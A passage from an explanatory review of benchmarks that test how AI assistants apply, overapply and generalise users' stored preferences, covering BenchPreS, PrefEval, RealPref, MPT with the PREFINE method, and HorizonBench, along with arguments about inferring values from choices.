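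Three of the paper's authors labelled the decisions, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-R1, acting as judge, then labels whether each message shows the preference. It doesn't have to decide whether the preference was appropriate, which avoids the problem that Liu and colleagues found. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 88.7% of 300 messages. The kappa is 0.77, the same as for RealPref's graders despite the higher raw agreement, because with only two possible labels, chance alone produces about 50% agreement.

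The results come as two rates:

- The appropriate application rate is the share of preferences that belong in a message and do appear in it.
- The misapplication rate is the share of preferences that don't belong in a message and appear anyway.

A model with good judgement would have a high appropriate application rate and a low misapplication rate. The table below gives both rates for the ten models, in percent. For four of them, it also gives the misapplication rate after the team added an instruction to include only preferences that suit the task.

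| Model | Appropriate application | Misapplication | Misapplication with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7 | 86.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 82.9 | 84.6 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.4 | 74.3 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 68.2 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6 | 61.2 | 40.7 |
| K-EXAONE-236B | 86.1 | 60.3 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8 | 58.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9 | 53.0 | 14.0 |
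| GPT-5.2 | 87.3 | 41.0 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 | 38.5 | – |

*BenchPreS* reports that models which apply preferences more often where they belong also misapply them more often. Gemini 3 Pro is highest on both rates and Mistral 7B is lowest on both, but the pattern is weak among the models in between. The correlation between the two rates is 0.49 across all ten models and falls below 0.1 without Mistral 7B. Six of the models have appropriate application rates between 86% and 89%, yet their misapplication rates range from 41% to 86%.

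Comparing the same model with and without reasoning gives better evidence. Reasoning raised both the application and misapplication rates in Qwen3-235B and K-EXAONE. It seems to have made these models more likely to use a preference, but no better at identifying when to use it. With the added instruction, however, Qwen3-235B had a lower misapplication rate with reasoning than without it.

The instruction worked very well for some models. Gemini 3 Pro went from the highest misapplication rate of the four to the lowest, while its appropriate application rate fell by less than four percentage points. This suggests it was already able to recognise that a comedian's tone doesn't suit a tax office, but didn't use that ability without the instruction. The standard prompt may be partly to blame, since it includes the line that stored memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed".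 But DeepSeek V3.2 still misapplied 41% of preferences with the instruction, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

The prompt also helps explain why these results differ from PrefEval's, where models hardly used preferences without a reminder. In *BenchPreS*, the preferences are listed just before the task, under a heading with an instruction to consider them. Making preferences easier to notice can stop models from neglecting them but can also lead models to overuse them.

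### Why PrefEval can't detect over-application

The preference is relevant in every PrefEval item, so an assistant that brought up every stored preference in every reply could score 100%. PrefEval's accuracy is therefore closest to an appropriate application rate, and an assistant with a given accuracy could have any misapplication rate. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 differ by 1.4 points in appropriate application and by 45.5 points in misapplication, so they would look practically equal on a test that measured only appropriate application.

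The mix of cases decides which assistant looks better. If a is the share of cases in which the preference belongs, then

share of right decisions = a × appropriate application + (1 − a) × (1 − misapplication).

In BenchPreS, a stored preference should be applied in about 34% of decisions, so an assistant with no memory, which never applies one, would get about 66% right. GPT-5.2 gets about 69% right and Gemini 3 Pro about 39%. In PrefEval, the preference should be applied 100% of the time, so the assistant with no memory would score close to zero. Neither the 34% nor the 100% is an estimate of how often a stored preference matters in ordinary use.

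The preferences in *BenchPreS* concern how a message is written. RPEval covers tastes, which are closer to the jazz example. For example, if a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to, a good assistant will set the preference aside. Feng and colleagues showed models one preference and one request, told them to judge whether the preference applied, and asked them to classify it as one to ignore, take into account or treat as decisive. When the right answer was to ignore it, people chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

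Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 did worst of the three large models, but the smallest model scored even lower, so these four results don't establish a trend. They do show that a general instruction to be selective isn't always enough, since every model tested was given one.

Memory systems can make the problem worse by supplying irrelevant preferences. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked questions unrelated to the user's interests and scored how well the answers kept personal details out. Without a memory, GPT-4o-mini had no personal details to include and scored 99.9 out of 100. It scored 78 with plain retrieval and between 38 and 48 with three memory systems, which kept returning memories even when none resembled the question. One of them, MemOS, was much better than retrieval at recalling facts about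 the user (78% against 49%), so a developer who looked only at recall would have chosen it. But poor recall did not prevent overuse, since Mem0 got just 6% on recall and still scored only 48 on the unrelated questions.

None of these rates reflects how serious a mistake is for the user. Somebody with a severe gluten intolerance would probably put up with many needless mentions of gluten to avoid one dangerous recommendation. *BenchPreS* records a failure in which a model signed a message to a property insurer as "Rambo", the nickname its user liked in chat. An assistant that had forgotten the preference would have served that user better.

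## Does a high score show that the model has understood what the user values?

In RealPref's item about lodging in Japan, the user prefers traditional inns (ryokans) to modern hotels because ryokans offer cultural authenticity and personalised service. A model that has picked up only one of these reasons, or only the preference itself, will still recommend a ryokan and pass.

Suppose every ryokan in Kyoto is full. If the user cares most about authenticity, a self-catering flat in an old wooden townhouse might be the next best choice. If the user cares most about service, a small modern guesthouse with attentive hosts would suit them better. An assistant needs the reason behind the preference to choose between the two, and the original question doesn't test whether it has that reason.

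Understanding what a user values can here simply mean answering new requests as those values require. A benchmark can test for this without settling whether language models understand anything in a richer sense.

### One choice fits several reasons

Suppose a user books a traditional inn, and an assistant considers two explanations: the user loves authenticity, or the user wants quiet. The two are equally likely beforehand, and either kind of user would book such an inn with a probability of 0.8. Bayes' rule says how the booking should change the odds:

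odds after = odds before × P(choice | authenticity) / P(choice | quiet)

The ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the odds stay even, however many more bookings of the same kind the user makes. Each booking gives the assistant more evidence that the user likes inns, but no evidence about why.

Then the user chooses to spend an evening in a lively old tavern. Someone who loves authenticity would do this with a probability of 0.7, and someone who wants quiet with a probability of 0.1. The odds are now 7 to 1, which makes authenticity 87.5% likely. This one choice was informative because it was much more likely under one explanation than the other.

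The same holds for test questions. Let d be the share of questions for which the right reason and the wrong one lead to different answers. A model that has the wrong reason but makes no other mistakes then scores

score = 1 − d.

If every question is about inns on quiet streets, d is zero and the model scores 100%. If the reasons disagree on one question in twenty, the model scores 95%, and the five-point loss is no larger than the error rate of PrefEval's judge.

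In PrefEval and the main part of RealPref, d is probably small. The questions test whether a model follows the user's preference rather than giving a generic answer. They don't test whether it can tell one possible reason for the preference from another, so it can usually answer correctly from the preference alone.

Asking about a new topic doesn't always show whether the model has understood what the user values. Someone who loves authenticity and someone who loves quiet might both enjoy a temple garden at dawn, so a question about sightseeing could fail to distinguish the two preferences. A question about lodging could distinguish them if it offered a choice between an old inn on a noisy festival route and a silent modern hotel.

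### Preferences the user never expressed

The three preferences per user that RealPref leaves out of the conversation come closer to such a test. Guo and colleagues call them generalised preferences. Their idea is that people often have similar reasons for their tastes in different areas, and that a user who explains a preference may expect the assistant to see the general tendency.

GPT-4.1 inferred these preferences from each user's original ones. The two main requirements were that each new preference follow from the same underlying reason, without new assumptions, and belong to a closely related area of life. For example, if a user wants bullet points and a concise structure in work emails, an assistant may reasonably outline a meeting summary the same way. It would over-generalise if it decided that the user is impatient and became blunt in casual chat. The instructions also called for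 preferences that follow from more than one of the originals.

In the published example, a user likes street food and fusion cooking but refuses classic fine dining, which she finds unadventurous and restrictive. She prefers quirky boutique hotels to large chains because their atmosphere inspires her work, and she enjoys experimenting with unusual make-up. GPT-4.1 inferred that she wants originality and novelty, and therefore that she dislikes formulaic blockbusters and prefers independent or experimental films.

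The evidence doesn't establish this, though it is a sensible guess. Many people who eat at street stalls and stay in quirky small hotels also love superhero films. Food, hotels and make-up are also probably not as closely related to cinema as work emails are to meeting summaries.

An example in GPT-4.1's instructions has a similar weakness. A user prefers home-cooked meals for health and quality, hikes to spend time in nature, and buys only cosmetics not tested on animals. The inferred preference is for natural, eco-friendly cleaning products. But she has a different reason for each of the three preferences, and a cleaning product that wasn't tested on animals can still pollute rivers. The inference works only if all three reasons belong to one "holistic and nature-oriented lifestyle", and assuming that is close to guessing her preferences from the type of person she seems to be.

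Guo and colleagues checked the inferences by hand. A tester saw the user's original preferences and a set of options, but not the generalised preference, and had to pick the option that would suit the user. The team kept the items that passed. This check can remove far-fetched inferences, but it may also let through items where the right option stands out from the others, a general problem with RealPref's four-option questions.

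To test the models, the team used free answers and histories of about 37,000 tokens in which users revealed their original preferences through experience. Guo and colleagues report the scores in a chart and describe three main results:

- Without a reminder, models did worse on generalised preferences than on original ones.
- A reminder to recall the user's preferences raised the scores on generalised preferences. For Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, they rose above the same models' scores on original preferences without a reminder.
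- GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved with the reminder, but they still scored lower on generalised preferences than they had on original ones without it.

The three weaker models had low scores on original preferences that were easy to beat, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had much higher scores to match, so the comparison doesn't show that the weaker models generalise better than GPT-5. Only the test of generalised preferences includes the reminder, so the result mixes how much the reminder raises scores with how much generalising lowers them. Measuring the effect of generalising alone would require testing both original and generalised preferences with the reminder.

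The results show that the models made some of these inferences only after a reminder, so part of the problem is the same as with ordinary preferences. GPT-5 still had some difficulty after the reminder.

A model could have that remaining difficulty even if it sees the reason. A generalised preference is only probable, so a careful assistant might suggest two experimental films and one popular thriller, which would get at most a 3 for alignment. A reply that says "since you like adventurous food, you may enjoy this film" refers to something the user said, but a strict judge could lower its awareness score for not naming her taste in films.

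A correct answer doesn't prove understanding either. Guo and colleagues compare generalisation to the way recommendation systems suggest new products from a user's history. Such a system can learn that people who book boutique hotels also watch independent films without representing why. It would then also suggest independent films to someone who eats street food only because it is cheap and would rather have a discount ticket to whatever is showing.

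### One tendency across different tools

*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) considers users much like the cheap eater. Its benchmark, MPT, tests assistants that act through software tools. To book a flight, for example, the assistant fills in fields such as the destination and seat class. Users often leave some fields open, and the assistant has to work out what they would want.

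In the main example, a user books a cheap restaurant, visits an attraction with free entry and rents a compact car. The user then says "Book a flight for my trip". None of the earlier sessions involved a flight, so the assistant can't look up which class the user usually flies. It has to infer from the other choices that the user wants to keep costs low, and fill in economy class.

MPT covers five such tendencies: low cost, high cost, a favourite celebrity, energy-saving settings at home, and doing things alone. Each can show up in at least two tools. Yoon and colleagues built 459 histories, averaging about 15 sessions each, from three existing collections of dialogues. They wrote requests that leave fields open, for a total of 4,695 test items.

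Yoon and colleagues divide the items into three tasks according to how often the history contains the value the assistant needs. In the 1,375 recall items, the value appears repeatedly, so the assistant can copy it. In the 1,944 induction items, it appears once and could be accidental, so the assistant needs support from choices made with other tools. In the 1,376 transfer items, it never appears, so the assistant has to infer it from other kinds of choice.

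The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B on requests that give no details beyond the request itself.

| Who answered, and from what | Value appears repeatedly | Value appears once | Value never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, full history | 52.7 | 48.1 | 21.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, full history | 65.5 | 52.2 | 14.2 |
| Average of five models, full history | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
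| Average of five models, retrieval | 31.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 |
| Average of five models, A-MEM notes | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| Average of five models, PREFINE | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

The drop from left to right fits the idea that transfer is harder than recall, but the columns also differ in subject. Only 48 of the recall items concern low cost, compared with 590 of the transfer items. Another 531 recall items concern habits that express none of the five tendencies, such as always flying with the same airline. Some of the drop may therefore be due to the subject matter rather than the extra inference.

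Comparing rows within a column avoids this problem and gives the clearest evidence that success with familiar preferences doesn't guarantee success with new cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-5 by 13 points when the value appeared repeatedly, but trailed it by 7 when the value never appeared. The memory system A-MEM raised the five-model average by 15 points in the first column and lowered it by 4 in the last. A developer who measured only recall would have concluded that A-MEM clearly improved the assistant's understanding of its users.

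### Checking a guess against everything the user did

The best results in the table come from PREFINE, a method that Yoon and colleagues developed along with the benchmark. PREFINE keeps a single short description of what the user tends to want and revises it after each session.

A model first proposes a description of the user's preferences based on the latest session and the previous description. The same model, under different instructions, then checks whether the proposal is supported by the user's whole record, remains consistent over time, and is general enough to apply elsewhere but specific enough to guide a choice. If the proposal fails, the model revises it, up to five times. In one example, the model rejects "prefers compact cars" because it is based on a single session and merely repeats what the user chose. The revised version, "prefers budget-friendly options", fits the user's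 choices from all seven sessions and later leads the assistant to book economy class.

The descriptions improved the score only when they were checked. In an experiment with the three smaller models, the score on requests without extra details was 29.7 with the full history, 21.5 with unchecked descriptions, and 13.4 when the model revised the descriptions five times without checking them. With the check, the score rose to 57.9. When the model revised without checking, it evidently tended to replace one unsupported account of the user with another.

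PREFINE's descriptions also helped with seven tools that were new to the system. On these tools, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 24.6 with the full history to 43.7 with the descriptions, and GPT-OSS-20B's rose from 41.7 to 66.7. But LangMem, another memory system, did nearly as well with GPT-OSS-20B, scoring 66.0.

Even with PREFINE, the five models averaged only 32.3 when the value never appeared in the history. They did worse when the history also contained choices that suggested the opposite preference, as nearly half of the combined histories do. On those transfer items, across both kinds of request, the score for the fields the user left open was 17.4 with PREFINE and 12.3 with the full history.

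### How close does MPT come to values?

Of MPT's five tendencies, only thrift and perhaps saving energy resemble values. In 372 of the transfer items, the assistant has to infer the user's favourite celebrity and, for example, choose music by someone whose films the user watches. This only requires carrying a preference from one tool to another, with no deeper reason involved. Another 160 items concern energy saving, but the setting is called "eco mode" in all three household appliances, so a model could get these right by matching the name.

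The items about cost are a better test, but they are unbalanced. The user prefers the cheap option in 590 of the transfer items and the expensive one in 44, so an assistant that always chose the cheap option would be right in 93% of these cases without knowing anything about the user. The models' low scores suggest that they weren't doing this, and they may often have left the field blank. But a future system could raise its score considerably just by choosing the cheap option by default.

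Users could also make the choices in MPT for more than one reason. The answer key treats compact cars and shared rides as signs of thrift, but they would equally suit a user who wants to limit emissions. Eco mode on a water heater saves energy and money. A booking at a one-star hotel would help separate the two explanations, because it makes sense for someone saving money but has little to do with emissions.

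Yoon and colleagues asked 19 people to judge which choices express a preference for low or high cost, and the participants agreed with the answer key 89.7% of the time. This shows that the key reflects a common reading of such choices, but it can't show why a particular user made them.

When the evidence conflicts, MPT's answer follows the majority, so if a user has made more cheap choices than expensive ones, the correct answer is the cheap one. This rule works for users who are merely inconsistent. But some users economise on transport so that they can spend more on food, and the rule treats the expensive restaurant as an exception to their thrift when it is the reason for it. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that they test only one stable preference at a time, and name preferences that change or combine as a natural extension.

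### Does a wrong account of the user cost much?

PREFINE writes its description of the user in plain words, so the team could compare the final descriptions with the tendencies that MPT assigns to each history and check whether accurate descriptions went with higher scores. The description captured at least one assigned tendency in 380 of the 459 histories (82.8%). Scores were 10.8 points higher for histories where the description matched the assigned tendency than for those where it contradicted it. For requests that included more details, the gap was 3.5 points.

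This is the most direct evidence in MPT that a better description of the user goes with better answers. But the 10.8-point drop when the description is wrong is modest compared with PREFINE's average of about 61 on requests without details. The true effect could be even smaller, since a confusing history makes both the description and the answers worse. It could also be larger, because a description that is wrong about cost may still be right about something else.

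In CUPID, success at describing a preference correlates with success at satisfying it. This seems to link high scores more closely to understanding, but the models never had to explain why the user wanted something.

Neither RealPref nor MPT can compare an inferred value with what a real person says about themselves. RealPref's users are fictional, and GPT-4.1 supplied their reasons. Yoon and colleagues assembled many of MPT's users from unrelated dialogues, so no real person can explain why one of these users rented a compact car. The claim that a high score is weak evidence of understanding therefore rests on how these benchmarks build their questions and how much worse models do on unfamiliar cases, not on a measured gap between what a model infers about people and what those people report.

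### When a reason stops applying

Knowing the reason for a preference should also help an assistant judge when the preference has lapsed. Suppose a user who has always stayed in hostels mentions a new, well-paid job. The assistant should start to consider hotels if the user chose hostels to save money, but not if the user goes there to meet other travellers. An assistant that has recorded only "likes hostels" can't tell which reason applies.

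HorizonBench (Li et al., 2026) requires the assistant to infer when a life event has altered a preference that the user stated earlier. Li et al. generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users from a structured model of the user's mental state, which records the source of every preference change. Inferring these changes is harder in HorizonBench's 4,245 test items than in PersonaMem's, where the user often announces the change.

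Correct answers about preferences that change after an event are better evidence of understanding than correct answers about stable preferences, provided that the same event leaves some users' preferences unchanged. If every user in the data who started a new job then chose more expensive hotels, a model could learn that rule and answer correctly without understanding the users' reasons.

### What choices alone can't settle

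The tavern seemed to settle the question about the inn only because the example supplied probabilities for how people with each motive behave. If users who want quiet often go along with what their friends suggest, their probability of ending up in the tavern might be 0.35 instead of 0.1. The odds in favour of authenticity would then be 2 to 1, making it only 67% likely, even though the user did the same things.

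*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) raises the same issue for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Estimating each person's goals from these judgements requires a model of how goals lead to choices. If that model describes people badly, the estimate may be poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran studies with people to test whether one can influence how they express their preferences to fit the model more closely, whereas researchers usually look for a better model.

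In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) make the more radical argument that many different combinations of what a person wants and how they act on it produce exactly the same behaviour. A traveller who always books the cheapest room may want to save money and be good at it. In principle, the traveller could also want to spend as much as possible but always choose the wrong room, or want nothing in particular and book whatever comes first in the list.

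Observing more bookings doesn't rule out the strange accounts, since each of them fits everything the traveller does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account doesn't solve the problem either, because some of the strange accounts are about as simple as the true one. An observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake to choose among them, and can't get those assumptions from behaviour alone.

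Chat assistants are in a better position than this argument might suggest, because their users talk to them. Someone who says "I can't sleep with traffic outside" has ruled out most of the alternatives. An assistant still has to assume that people usually mean what they say, but few users would object to that. The argument matters most where the only evidence is the user's choices, as in MPT and many of PrefEval's choice items, and where an assistant assumes that every choice was deliberate.

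### Does an assistant need to know the reason?

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that the assistant doesn't need to understand what the user values. If a user avoids pork and alcohol, an assistant can recommend suitable restaurants without knowing whether the reason is religion, health or taste, and the user is no worse off.

Trying to find the reason for a preference can even do harm. An assistant that guesses the reason is religious might start to mention religious holidays, which would be a mistake if the real reason is gout and could be unwelcome if the user is religious but never brought it up. Yoon and colleagues describe inferring unstated preferences as a form of profiling, and warn that a deployed system could use it to steer people's choices. They recommend showing users the description so that they can correct it. Inferring a value wrongly is also likely to do more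 damage than inferring a preference wrongly, because a value affects answers on many subjects.

The reply works as long as new requests resemble old ones. It fails in cases like the full ryokans, where the assistant has to find a substitute, and it can fail within a single topic. Some people avoid gluten because they have coeliac disease and others because they feel better without it. Both would be happy with a restaurant that has a gluten-free menu. But if the kitchen fries its gluten-free food in the same oil as its breaded fish, the user with coeliac disease needs to know and the other may not care, and the assistant can't learn this difference from a list of their favourite restaurants.

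Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend a broader version of this objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences don't adequately represent human values, because a ranking of options leaves out the meaning of the values behind it. A ranking can record that a user prefers the ryokan to the hotel, but not what the user finds hospitable or authentic about it. They also point out that some values have no common scale, so a user may have no fixed rate for trading authenticity for quiet.

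"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would have to negotiate and agree on. It doesn't conclude that an assistant should learn as much as possible about each person's values. For an assistant that books travel, a hotel concierge is a reasonable comparison. A good concierge remembers that a guest sleeps badly and offers a room at the back, but doesn't speculate aloud about the guest's faith or finances.

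A concierge who isn't sure why a guest likes quiet old inns can also ask. A single question, such as "Is it the old building you like, or the quiet?", could settle what ten bookings at such inns would leave open. Yoon and colleagues describe clarifying questions as the direct solution when a request leaves something out, and inference as a way to spare users the interruption. The better choice depends on how serious a mistake would be. An assistant can reasonably guess economy class if the user can change it before paying. An assistant that is unsure whether its user has coeliac disease should ask before recommending the fish restaurant.
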